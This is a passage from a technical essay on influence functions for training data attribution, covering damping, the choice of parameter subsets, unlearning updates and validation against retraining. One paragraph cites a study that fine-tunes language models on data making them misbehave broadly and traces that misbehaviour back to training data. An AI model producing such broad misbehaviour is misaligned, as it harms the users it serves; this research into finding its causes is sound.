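for all gradients without components in zero-curvature directions. $I_0$ is an example's self-influence without damping. They also show that for Gaussian random matrices, no general guarantee can do better than $d_\delta/\varepsilon^2$.

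The error this guarantee allows can be large relative to the damped score. In the invented network, an example with typical gradient components has a self-influence of 10,100 without damping and 198 with a damping of 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee allows an error of 1,010, about five times the damped score. The actual error may be far smaller, but a practitioner should measure it against the damped scores.

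Projection can also mix the test gradient's zero-curvature components, which shouldn't affect the score, with other directions. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on this leakage that contains the factor $1/\delta+2\lambda_{\max}/\delta^2$. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, this factor is 3 for a damping of 1 and 20,100 for a damping of 0.01, so small damping needs a more accurate projection. In their experiments, the leakage fell quickly as $m$ grew.

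Those experiments used two MNIST classifiers and a ResNet-9 for two CIFAR classes, each with 5,000 training examples. The projection error began to fall once $m$ was about as large as the effective dimension, but $m$ had to be 10 to 100 times the effective dimension to get close to the best LDS. More damping kept reducing the projection error because it made the score less sensitive to curvature, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate damping value.

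### Do the findings conflict?

Hu and colleagues conclude that discarding low-curvature directions is safe, and note that this appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. The two results have different targets. A projection can accurately reproduce a damped score that predicts retraining poorly. In that case, the damping has already removed most of the information that the low-curvature directions could have added.

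How much it removes depends on the damping and on which scores you need. The table is for the same invented network, with gradient components at their typical sizes. For two unrelated examples, the terms have random signs and partly cancel, so the last two columns give typical magnitudes.

| Damping | Self-influence, steep part | Self-influence, flat part | Unrelated pair, steep part | Unrelated pair, flat part |
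|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 5,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 99 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |

At a damping of 0.0001, which Wang and colleagues used for the projection experiment, dropping the flat directions would ruin the scores. At 0.01, dropping them would change the score of an unrelated pair by about 10% and halve an example's self-influence, even though each flat eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller than the damping. The main comparisons on MNIST and FashionMNIST used a damping of 0.0052, so the flat directions probably mattered less there than in the projection experiment.

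Noise explains part of the disagreement with Schioppa and colleagues. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 0.0001 and the estimate is too high or too low by 0.001. Without damping, the correct weight is 10,000, but the estimated weight is either 909 or −1,111. With a damping of 0.01, the correct weight is 99 and the estimates are 90 and 110. Dropping the direction would be better than using an undamped inverse with this much noise, but damping reduces the error to about 10% and keeps the direction.

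The noise also depends on the amount of computation. For the larger MNIST network, Schioppa and colleagues estimated each Hessian-vector product from a batch of 512 examples. Recomputing the top eigenvalues with the full dataset gave nearly identical results, so the noise had little effect on the steep directions, though it could still have had a large effect on the flat ones. A solver that averages over many batches and shrinks its step size, as ASTRA does, can estimate flat directions much more accurately.

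Some disagreement may remain, because nobody in this dispute has compared truncation with damping on the same network for both finding mislabelled examples and predicting retraining. For predicting retraining, the evidence favours damping over truncation. For finding mislabelled examples, the choice seems to matter less, since wrong labels produce large gradients in many directions and even random directions find most of them. (Lyu and colleagues have a separate reason to avoid low-curvature directions, which is to keep the error small when they edit a model.)

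### A procedure for choosing the damping

Published damping defaults differ too much to copy. Klochkov and Liu use a damping of 5 to demonstrate their settings. For LoGRA, Li and colleagues follow a common rule that sets the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue. The average eigenvalue of Mistral's whole Gauss-Newton Hessian is about 0.00008, so applying the rule to that matrix would give a damping of 0.000008, about 600,000 times smaller than 5. Projected gradients have larger average eigenvalues because the same total is spread over fewer dimensions. For their own method, Li and colleagues averaged only the eigenvalues they kept, then switched to half the average over all eigenvalues because it was more stable.

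A more reliable approach starts from the target and the training run:

1. **Decide what the score should predict.** If the target is the PBRF, the damping is part of the definition, so any value is correct as long as one reports it. If the target is retraining only the last layer to convergence, the damping should equal the weight decay, which is real curvature that the Gauss-Newton Hessian of the data leaves out. Any more would add error.

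2. **For full retraining, start from the length of training.** A reasonable starting value is the damping of about $1/(\eta T)$ that comes from stopping after $T$ steps of size $\eta$, plus the weight decay. The MNIST network of Wang and colleagues trained for 1,920 steps of size 0.03, which a momentum of 0.9 makes equivalent to about 0.3. That gives 0.0017, and the weight decay of 0.001 brings it to 0.0027. They split training into three segments and used the damping for one segment, 0.0052. For a FashionMNIST network trained for only three epochs, their method gave 0.10. Optimisers like Adam have no equally simple formula, so there the layer average is a better start.

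3. **Try a range around that value,** for example from a tenth of it to ten times it. Each solve must be accurate enough for its damping. With the plain solver, $3/(\alpha\delta)$ steps bring even the flattest direction to 95% of its final weight. With a preconditioned solver, use the doubling check from the previous section.

4. **Measure the noise.** Recompute some scores with different random batches for the curvature. If the ranking changes, use more data or more iterations first, and raise the damping only if that is too expensive.

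5. **Choose by retraining, on held-out test examples.** Use one set of test examples to find the damping with the best LDS, or the best agreement with whichever retraining target applies, and another set to report the result. If retraining is too expensive, report only conclusions that hold over the whole range. An example that is helpful at a damping of 0.001 and harmful at 0.01 shouldn't be called either.

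6. **Compress the calculation afterwards.** Hu and colleagues also recommend choosing the damping with a large projection and then finding the smallest projection that preserves the result. With truncated eigenvalues, give the remaining directions a weight of $1/\delta$ rather than zero.

7. **Compare the last layer with the full model at the damping chosen for use.** Both calculations need the same constant. A separate damping for each layer, as in the layer-average rule, would mix the effect of the damping with the effect of leaving out the featurizer.

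## Choosing the parameter subset: what the experiments show

Besides the last layer, researchers have computed influence from the first layers, from every few layers, and from blocks of parameters chosen to suit the data they wanted to remove. They picked these subsets by position in the network, gradient size or a mix of gradients and curvature, without checking the eigenvalue condition of Kounavis and colleagues.

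The studies are hard to compare because they measure success differently. Some compare influence scores from a subset of parameters with scores from all layers, others compare the subset's predictions with the results of retraining, and others test how useful the scores are for a task such as finding mislabelled data. Only the first comparison tests whether the subset gives a good approximation of the full-model scores.

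### Sampling layers throughout the network

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared influence scores from a sample of layers, which take less computation, with scores from all layers. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuned on datasets that make a language model misbehave well beyond the topic of the data, such as bad medical advice or mistakes in school maths. The scores were calculated using EK-FAC with a damping of 0.001. When only every fifth or sixth layer was kept, the correlation with the all-layer scores was above 0.9 in almost all settings. The exceptions were the medical and maths datasets, where the correlation was 0.6 to 0.7.

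This is good evidence for sampling layers, but it doesn't carry over to using a single layer. Suppose a network has $L$ layers whose scores all vary by the same amount, and the scores of any two layers have a correlation of $c$. The sum over $m$ of the layers then has a correlation with the sum over all of them of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,(1+(L-1)c)}{L\,(1+(m-1)c)}}.$$

The table gives this correlation for a network with 30 layers.

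| Correlation between two layers | One layer | Every fifth layer | Every second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2/3 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Adding up the scores from six layers can therefore produce a correlation of 0.9 even if the layers agree only weakly with each other, because their differences average out. Any one of those layers alone would reach only 0.6. The last layer could exceed 0.6 if its scores were much larger than the other layers', or fall below it if its scores were unusual.

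The all-layer scores in this comparison also only approximate full-model influence, because EK-FAC ignores the coupling between layers. The sampled score is therefore a sum of some of the terms in the all-layer score. The high correlations show that the layers' scores broadly agree, but not how much the sampled or all-layer score would change if the calculation included the coupling.

For their main results, Kowal and colleagues used all the self-attention layers and left out the multilayer perceptron layers. They found that the attention layers performed about as well and needed much less memory. They judged performance by how well the scores picked out the data that caused the misbehaviour, so this finding is about usefulness.

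### Gradient cancellation and the case for early layers

The best-known argument for using the first layers comes from Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better than Last for Language Data Influence*. As Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, recount it, the argument starts from weights whose gradients cancel. If some training examples push a weight up and others push it down by the same amount, training barely changes the weight. But each example's own gradient can still be large, so the weight can add a lot to the influence scores. Yeh and colleagues considered such contributions mostly noise and proposed leaving these weights out. They measured the cancellation in a set of weights $W$ by

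$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_i\lVert\nabla_WL(z_i)\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the net change in the weights. A value of 1 means that all the gradients point the same way, and a large value means that most of them cancel.

Cancellation was lowest in the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, which stores a list of numbers for each word or word piece. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommended scoring examples with the embeddings alone. Their method takes a plain gradient dot product over only the words that the training and test examples share. To test it, they removed the training examples scored as most harmful to a given test example and checked whether the model's confidence in the correct class changed as expected. Scores from layers with less cancellation predicted the change better. This test measures the effect of removal, so it is more relevant here than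 a test on a practical task, but it covers groups of examples, one scoring method and fairly small models such as RoBERTa.

The argument about cancellation is weak for leave-one-out effects. At a minimum without weight decay, the training gradients for each weight sum to zero, so they cancel completely at convergence. Suppose one example has a gradient of $+10$ in some weight and another has a gradient of $-10$. The two cancel, so the weight doesn't move. Removing one example leaves the other's gradient uncancelled, and the weight moves. So a weight that didn't change during training can still matter when an example is removed.

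How far a weight moves depends on the curvature, which a plain dot product ignores. For example, two training examples might have gradients of $+10$ and $-10$ in one weight and $+1$ and $-1$ in another. If a test example has gradients of 10 and 1 in those weights, its dot product with the first training example gets 100 from the first weight and 1 from the second. But large opposing gradients usually come with high curvature. If the curvature in each weight is about equal to the average squared gradient, it is 100 in the first and 1 in the second, and dividing by it leaves each weight contributing 1 to the influence score. Cancellation is therefore mainly a problem for dot products, and the inverse Hessian corrects much of it.

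Cancellation in embeddings may also be low because a word's embedding gets a gradient only from examples that contain the word. If a word appears in only one training example, nothing can cancel its gradient, and $C$ is exactly 1. Vitel and Chhabra found a value of 1 for most embedding weights, but infinite cancellation for some that had gradients from two or more examples.

Restricting the score to shared words also has a drawback. If a training review calls a film "dreadful" and the test review calls it "awful", those two words add nothing to the score, no matter how much the model learned about negative reviews from the training review.

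### Filtering mislabelled data with different layers

Vitel and Chhabra tested layers on a practical task, which was cleaning up a training set. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and four models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. For each combination they did the following:

1. Add noise to the training data and fine-tune the model on it.
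2. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
3. Score the training examples separately with the embeddings, four groups of attention layers, and the classification head, which is the last layer.
4. Remove the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, meaning those that look most harmful.
5. Retrain on the rest and record the best test accuracy.

They repeated this with ten random seeds and three kinds of score: the gradient dot product, the cosine similarity between gradients, and DataInf, which quickly approximates the inverse Hessian by swapping the order of averaging and inverting. The table lists the combinations that did best when they averaged the scores over validation examples. A combination's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it won.

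| Model | Strongest combinations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | DataInf on layers 18–23 | 0.70 |
| | Cosine similarity on layers 12–17 | 0.56 |
| | Dot product on the embeddings | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | DataInf on layers 4–7 | 0.64 |
| | Removing examples at random | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | DataInf on layers 0–6 and 7–13, cosine similarity on layers 7–13 | Joint first |
| Mistral 7B | DataInf on layers 8–15 | 0.71 |
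| | DataInf on layers 0–7 | 0.69 |

The classification head usually did worst. On Mistral, the best layers gave accuracies 10% to 15% higher than the worst. Vitel and Chhabra conclude that middle attention layers are the better choice. That fits Qwen and Mistral, but in RoBERTa the late layers were best. In Llama no layer beat random removal, so a ranking of its layers means little.

They also found almost no connection between cancellation and the accuracy after filtering, with rank correlations between $-0.3$ and $0.3$ for the different layer groups. They also prove that including weights with high cancellation can make it easier to tell a mislabelled example from a clean one. In the example with gradients of $+10$ and $-10$, if the first training example is mislabelled and the second is clean, a validation example with a gradient of 1 in that weight gives them scores of 10 and $-10$, which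 separates them well. The theorem only guarantees that some validation example like this exists, and for others the same weight could make the separation worse.

None of this directly refutes Yeh and colleagues, because the experiments had different goals and the same layer may not be best for both. Yeh and colleagues removed examples that mattered for one test example, while Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% of the data to improve accuracy on a whole task.

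### Combining scores from many examples

The ranking of the layers also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores from different validation examples and layers. They compared three rules:

- **Mean:** average the scores.
- **Rank:** let each validation example and layer rank the training examples, then add up the ranks.
- **Vote:** let each validation example and layer give $k$ votes to the training example with the lowest score, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes go first.

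Voting usually did best for DataInf and the dot product, but it made cosine similarity worse. Voting moved the dot product on the classification head from 12th place to 1st on Mistral, and from 10th to 2nd on RoBERTa. So the last layer's poor results came largely from averaging, and they don't show that its gradients carry little information about bad data.

A likely reason is that a few validation examples dominate the average, since those the model gets badly wrong have far larger last-layer gradients than the others. Voting limits how much any one example counts. Both Rank and Vote also leave out the validation examples the model gets wrong, so the experiment can't separate the effect of voting from that of dropping them.

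Voting is only good for ranking, because the number of votes doesn't predict how much retraining would change the loss, whereas the sum of the influence scores over several test examples predicts the change in their total loss.

Vitel and Chhabra's comparison of scores from different layers does bear on the approximation itself. They found strong agreement within the early, middle and late layers but only weak correlations between these groups. By the reasoning in the table for 30 layers, a late layer would then approximate the sum over all layers poorly unless its scores were much larger than those of the other layers. Layers sampled across the whole depth would do better because they would include some from each group.

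They also looked for a way to compare layers that takes less compute than retraining. The share of mislabelled examples that a method removed had a rank correlation with final accuracy of 0.4 to 0.7 when they averaged the scores, and up to 0.9 when they used voting on Mistral. This share is a reasonable first check for data cleaning if one has planted the wrong labels and so knows where they are.

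### Last-layer scores and membership inference

Dorseuil and colleagues identified the CIFAR-10 examples most exposed to membership inference faster and more reliably with last-layer scores than with full-network scores. They measured the true exposure by training 200 models on random halves of the data and attacking each one. They got similar results on a dataset of California house prices. The table shows how many of the most exposed examples each score identified and its rank correlation with exposure over all examples.

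| | CIFAR-10, last layer | CIFAR-10, full network | House prices, last layer | House prices, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per model | 30 seconds | 2.2 hours | 10 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Share of the top 1% found | 24% | 15% | 46% | 25% |
| Share of the top 5% found | 48% | 41% | 33% | 24% |
| Rank correlation with exposure | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.297 | 0.266 |

For this task, the last layer is probably an adequate replacement for the full network, at least in these two cases. But the experiment compares each score with the exposure, not with the other score. If two scores have correlations of $a$ and $b$ with the same third quantity, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

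$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, that range goes from 0.34 to almost 1. For the house prices, it goes from $-0.84$ to almost 1, so the two scores could rank the examples in nearly opposite orders and still produce these results. The large difference in how many of the top 1% each score found suggests that they rank the top examples differently.

Both scores also measure self-influence, so even close agreement between their rankings wouldn't guarantee that they agree on how a training example influences a different test example.

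The full-network calculation also looks weak as a benchmark. On CIFAR-10, ranking the examples by training loss found 17% of the top 1%, slightly more than full-network influence did. The heavy damping in the full-network calculation may explain this.

Last-layer influence didn't always beat simpler methods either. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Dorseuil and colleagues had to use K-FAC for the last layer because of its size. Keeping the top 5% of examples by last-layer influence captured 19% of the most exposed 1%, while ranking by training loss captured 22%. Some of these models fitted their training data almost perfectly, and the leverage ranked examples in nearly the same order as the loss, so the leverage added little.

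### A least-squares update on selected parameters

Lyu and colleagues use a subset of the parameters to edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Their method, which they call a generalized influence function, differs from subset influence.

Let $b$ be the sum of the removed examples' gradients divided by $n$. Removing the examples leaves the loss with a gradient of $-b$, and moving the parameters by $\Delta$ changes it to about $H\Delta-b$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. Some $\Delta$ makes this gradient zero if all the parameters can move, but if only a subset $J$ can move, the gradient has more components to cancel than there are parameters to adjust.

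The usual solution is to freeze the other parameters and ignore their slopes. It solves

$$H_{JJ}\,\Delta_J=b_J,$$

where $H_{JJ}$ is the subset's own block of the Hessian. This is the update behind last-layer influence, apart from the use of the remaining data's Hessian. Lyu and colleagues instead keep all the slopes in view and make the total of their squares as small as possible:

$$\Delta_J=\arg\min_{\Delta}\lVert H_{:J}\,\Delta-b\rVert^2=(H_{:J}^\top H_{:J})^{-1}H_{:J}^\top b.$$

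Here $H_{:J}$ contains all rows of the Hessian columns for the selected parameters, so it includes their coupling with the frozen parameters. The two updates are identical if there is no such coupling, or if the full update moves only the selected parameters.

The two can differ a lot when the coupling is strong. Take the two-parameter network from before, with a misalignment of 10° and $k=100$, and remove an example with a last-layer gradient of 1 and no featurizer gradient. Leaving out the factor of $1/n$, the updates are:

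| Update | Movement of the last layer | Size of the remaining slope |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.97 | 0 |
| Last layer, rest frozen | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Last layer, least squares | 0.013 | 0.97 |

Freezing removes the slope in the last layer but creates a much larger one in the featurizer. The least-squares update avoids this by barely changing the parameters. That makes it a cautious way to edit a model, but it greatly underestimates influence, giving 1.4% of the full-model value compared with 26% for ordinary last-layer influence.

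Freezing gives the lowest loss that the subset can reach in the quadratic approximation, and least squares gives the smallest remaining slope. Neither brings the selected parameters as close as possible to their retrained values. Least squares also makes the influence scores asymmetric, so the effect of example A on example B generally differs from the effect of B on A.

### Curvature against lost gradient

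Lyu and colleagues extend their full-parameter error bound to this update. For a fully converged model, the bound becomes

$$|\text{error}|\le\frac{C_f}{\sigma}\left(\frac{C_H}{2}\lVert\Delta_J\rVert^2+\rho\right),$$

with the same constants $C_f$, $C_H$ and $\sigma$ as before. The new term $\rho$ is the size of the slope that no movement of the selected parameters can cancel. With all parameters free, $\rho$ is zero and the earlier bound returns.

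A good subset should therefore avoid low-curvature directions, where the step $\Delta_J$ gets long, while still being able to cancel most of the slope. Leaving parameters out never reduces the smallest singular value of $H_{:J}$, so it can't lengthen the worst-case step. But the actual step can still be longer than the step using all parameters if the subset is badly chosen.

Lyu and colleagues propose three ways of choosing parameters, all of which rank small blocks within the network:

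- **Curvature-aware selection** scores a block by $b_B^\top(C_B+\lambda I)^{-1}b_B$, where $b_B$ is the block's part of $b$ and $C_B$ is an estimate of its curvature.
- **Top gradients** picks the units of each layer with the largest gradients on the data to remove.
- **Top outputs** picks the units with the largest activations on that data, which takes only a forward pass.

For a given gradient, the curvature-aware rule gives a higher score as the curvature falls, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as penalising low curvature. Ignoring the small constant $\lambda$, a block with a gradient of 1 scores about 1 if its curvature is 1 and about 100 if its curvature is 0.01. The formula in effect computes the block's self-influence on the removed data. The rule may still pick good blocks because gradients tend to be small where the curvature is low.

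They measured both parts of the bound on a small MNIST network, with 10% of the parameters selected. The "step term" is $\frac{C_H}{2}\lVert\Delta_J\rVert^2$. Accuracy is measured on the digits that should be retained.

| Selected parameters | Step term | Lost gradient $\rho$ | Accuracy on remaining digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.095 | 0 | 93.4% |
| Curvature-aware | 1.080 | 0.0048 | 95.0% |
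| Top gradients | 1.084 | 0.0049 | 94.9% |
| Random | 1.210 | 0.0047 | 87.9% |
| Curvature-aware, reversed | 1.317 | 0.0055 | 57.1% |

The subsets with a lower bound did better, as the theory predicts. But the best subset lowers the bound by only 0.9%, which can hardly explain a gain of 1.6 percentage points in accuracy. The lost gradient also barely varies between subsets, and it is lowest for the random subset. The choice of parameters clearly matters, but this bound only partly explains why.

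### Removing a class with 10% of the parameters

The main experiment removes one whole class from the training data. A good edit keeps accuracy on the other classes close to that of a retrained model and reduces accuracy on the removed class to zero. The table gives accuracy on the remaining classes first, then on the removed class. The experiments on the two text datasets used a small BERT model.

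| Data | Retrained | All parameters | Rest frozen | Least squares, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 / 0 | 93.4 / 1.3 | 86.8 / 4.0 | 95.0 / 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9 / 0 | 84.5 / 0.6 | 80.0 / 1.4 | 85.9 / 0.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.5 / 0 | 93.9 / 0.1 | 93.8 / 0 | 95.1 / 0 |
| Newsgroups | 65.5 / 0 | 60.1 / 5.8 | 62.5 / 14.7 | 65.5 / 0 |
| PubMed abstracts | 87.6 / 0 | 86.6 / 2.5 | 83.7 / 3.7 | 87.2 / 1.6 |

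On all five datasets, the least-squares update came closest to retraining in accuracy on the remaining classes. Freezing the parameters outside the subset did worse than using all the parameters on four of the datasets, and on Newsgroups it left much more of the removed class behind. So restricting the calculation to a subset helps only if the subset is well chosen, and the form of the update matters too.

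These comparisons with retraining are much coarser than a leave-one-out test, because two models can have the same accuracy but quite different losses on individual examples. The results also provide little evidence about the inverse Hessian. On three of the five datasets, an edit based on gradient dot products, with no curvature, kept more accuracy on the remaining classes than full-parameter influence did.

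Lyu and colleagues also propose a solver for the least-squares update that doesn't need damping, and report that its error is about a tenth of the best alternative's. The comparison is uneven because they measure their solver's error as the remaining slope multiplied by $H_{:J}^\top$, which shrinks mistakes in flat directions, but measure the other solvers' error as the remaining slope alone. Their solver also squares the curvature, so a direction with a curvature of 0.01 becomes one of 0.0001. With a step size of 1, it then needs about 10,000 steps, instead of about 100, to cut the error in that direction to 37% of its initial value.

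### Removing one example instead of a class

The advantage of a subset in this experiment may well disappear when only a single example is removed. In the error bound, the step term scales with the square of the removed gradient, while the lost gradient $\rho$ scales linearly with it, so $\rho$ matters more relative to the step term as the removal gets smaller.

In the MNIST measurements, the curvature-aware subset lowers the step term by 0.0147 and adds a $\rho$ of 0.0048. If the removed gradient had the same direction and curvature but were less than about a third as large, the reduction in the step term would be smaller than $\rho$, and the bound would favour using all the parameters. With 60,000 training images, a single image would need a gradient of length 130 to reach that threshold. Most images in a well-trained model should have far smaller gradients.

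The parameter subset also depends on which data is removed. Removing a class requires only one subset. Ranking 50,000 training examples individually would require a separate subset for each example, and differences between the subsets would affect the ranking. Using the same subset for every example avoids this, but the subset is then no longer tailored to the data being removed.

The advice to avoid low-curvature directions suits model editing, where too large a step can damage the whole model. But for predicting the results of retraining, the projection experiment by Wang and colleagues supports keeping these directions, at least those with curvature above 0.00001.

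### Which subset to use

**The last layer** is the obvious choice if training changed nothing else, because last-layer influence then equals full-model influence. It also suits image classifiers with few classes when the scores only need to be useful for a task they can be tested on, such as finding exposed examples. For a network trained end to end, the main argument for it is speed, and there is little evidence that its scores track the full model's.

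In language models, even the speed advantage can disappear. With 4,000 features and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the output layer has 400 million weights, which is more than many whole networks have. One then has to approximate the last layer's Hessian too.

**The embeddings** make sense for plain gradient dot products on text, especially in smaller models, where they did well in experiments by Yeh et al. and by Vitel and Chhabra. Their gradients take little storage because most words don't appear in any given example. The embeddings are a poor choice if examples can affect each other without sharing words.

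**A sample of layers spread over the whole depth** is the best-supported approximation to using every layer. Using every second layer is a cautious start, since Kowal and colleagues found that correlations fell on two of their four datasets at wider spacings. Predicting the size of an effect also requires scaling up the sum over the sampled layers, for example doubling it if half the layers are missing. This scaling assumes that the missing layers contribute as much on average as the sampled ones, and it doesn't change the ranking.

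**Blocks selected for the data** are worth trying for removing a class or another large group from a model, but are not a good basis for comparing single training examples.

It helps to count the trained parameters before choosing any of these subsets. After fine-tuning with LoRA, they may be less than 1% of the network. Retraining to measure the effect of the fine-tuning data would change only those parameters, and it may be feasible to compute influence over all of them.

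## Validating the scores on a trained model

Only tests can show whether last-layer scores fail to predict retraining on a particular model, though theory can explain why they might. The order that takes the least compute is to compare last-layer scores with full-model scores, then full-model scores with small changes to the trained model, and finally with retraining from scratch. This order also makes a failure easier to trace than a single comparison of last-layer scores with retraining.

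### Last-layer against full-model scores

The comparison from the section on dominant directions, with 20 test examples, 1,000 training examples and the same damping for both scores, is a good start. Four measures are worth reporting, because any of them can look good while another is bad:

- **Ratio.** Divide each last-layer score by the full-model score, leaving out pairs whose full-model score is close to zero. A steady ratio of 0.3 only calls for rescaling. If the ratio ranges from −1 to 3, no rescaling will help.
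- **Sign.** Count how often the signs agree, with a separate count for the largest full-model scores. Disagreements near zero rarely matter.
- **Rank correlation.** Calculate it separately for each test example, and again among training examples with similar losses.
- **Overlap of the top examples.** This requires scores for the whole training set, at least for a few test examples. A random 1,000 out of 50,000 training examples contains on average only 0.4 of the overall top 20.

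The overlap can be good even if the correlation is poor. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK, an attribution method that treats the network as linear and projects its gradients. The linear approximation causes substantial error, but the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones.

If the last-layer and full-model rankings mostly agree on the top examples but not on the rest, one can use the full model to rescore only the 500 examples with the highest last-layer scores. If large last-layer scores have the wrong sign, the calculation needs to include more layers. More training data or a better retraining test won't correct the signs, because the last-layer and full-model scores come from the same trained model.

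### Full-model scores against changes to the trained model

The next comparison is with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which changes one example's weight while keeping the model close to its trained state. A reasonable sample is 40 training examples, half from the top of the full-model ranking and half chosen at random. For each example, one can optimise the PBRF objective starting from the trained parameters, and then plot the actual changes in test loss against the predicted ones.

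If the points don't lie close to a line, the first thing to try is doubling the number of solver iterations. If that doesn't help, the next step is to repeat some runs with a tenth of the weight change. If the scores match retraining at the smaller change, the code works and removing the whole example is too large a step for a linear approximation. A slope above 1 suggests high leverage, and the correction from the section on retraining error can reduce its effect. A mismatch even at a tiny weight change suggests a bug, such as weight decay missing from the solver.

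The next step is to train the model further with and without each example, using the same batch order, and take the difference. If the scores match the PBRF but not this difference, the likely causes are the damping and unfinished training. Using less damping, or training the original model for longer before recomputing the scores, may help.

### Full-model scores against retraining from scratch

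Only retraining from scratch can show that the result depends on where training started. If the scores pass the earlier tests but fail this one, averaging them over several separately trained models may help. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores vary considerably when only the order of the data changes, so one model's ranking is partly due to chance in its training run. More weight decay may also help, but it changes the model. If neither works, the scores can only support claims about the existing model.

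### Why good results at each stage are not enough

The last test is still needed when the earlier ones go well. For a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF but −0.55 with retraining from scratch. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 20 removals, but it is far below 0.98.

Let $a$ be the correlation between last-layer and full-model scores, and $b$ the correlation between full-model scores and retraining. By the same formula as in the membership inference comparison, the correlation $r$ between last-layer scores and retraining then satisfies

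$$r\;\ge\;ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

A LessWrong post, *when is correlation transitive*, uses angles to prove that two sets of scores can each correlate positively with a third but not with each other. After subtracting the means, each set of scores is a vector, and the correlation of two sets is the cosine of the angle between them. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°. Two such angles can add up to about 91°, which gives a correlation of −0.02.

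| Correlation at each stage | Minimum after two stages | After two stages, if the errors are unrelated | Minimum after three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | −0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The minimum is the worst case, in which the errors at the two stages reinforce each other. But the errors could easily be related here, since flat directions cause errors at both stages. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, work out which pairs of correlations guarantee a given level for the third. If the two correlations are equal, each must be at least 0.87 to guarantee that the third is at least 0.5.

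The inequality also holds for rank correlations, as long as all of them are computed on the same examples. It may not hold if the first correlation is computed on random training examples and the second on the most influential ones. Once the retraining runs exist, comparing their results directly with the last-layer scores takes almost no extra work.

### The cost of measuring one removal

Suppose that retraining on the same data with different random seeds changes the test loss with a standard deviation of $s$, and that removing one example changes the average loss by $d$. With $R$ independent runs in each arm (with and without the example), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/R}$. For the effect to be twice its standard error,

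$$R=\frac{8s^2}{d^2}.$$

If $s$ is 0.01 and $d$ is 0.001, this is 800 runs per arm, or 1,600 in total for one training example. With that many runs, a standard significance test would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs.

Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired runs have a correlation of $c$, that number is multiplied by $1-c$, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 800 runs to 80. In a neural network, though, a small difference early in training can grow until the paired runs have little in common. A few pairs are enough for a rough estimate of $c$.

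In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise on datasets small enough to remove each training example in turn. They used 150 images from three MNIST classes and 500 images from CIFAR-10, with ten training runs per dataset and five checkpoints from each run. For every pair of training and test images, they tested whether the leave-one-out effect differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values for a small convolutional network. If no removal had an effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5.

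| What varied between runs | MNIST, three classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The value of 0.692 suggests that the test isn't perfectly calibrated, so the table is better for comparing settings than for estimating exact error rates. Fixing the initialisation clearly helped on MNIST, but most CIFAR-10 effects were still hard to tell from noise.

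Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating scores only on pairs with little noise. This makes the evaluation more reliable, but it probably favours pairs with large effects, so good results on those pairs don't show that the other scores are accurate.

Comparing averages can also miss a real effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

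### What LDS measures

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids most of this computation by removing many examples at once. If the effects of single examples add up and have standard deviation $v$, leaving out random halves of $n$ examples changes the output with standard deviation $v\sqrt n/2$. For $v=0.001$ and 50,000 examples, that is 0.11, eleven times the run-to-run noise in the example above. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced LDS and estimates that 100 to 500 models are enough.

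The noise can still be large in practice. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained three networks many times on random halves of their data and measured $\kappa$, the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. With $R$ runs per subset, noise divides the correlation by $\sqrt{1+\kappa/R}$. The table shows the resulting correlation for a perfect prediction. The last column gives a rough estimate, $2\kappa n$, of the runs needed per arm for a single removal of typical size, assuming that effects are additive.

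| Network and data | $\kappa$ | Best LDS, one run per subset | Best LDS, five runs | Runs per arm for one typical removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 340,000 |
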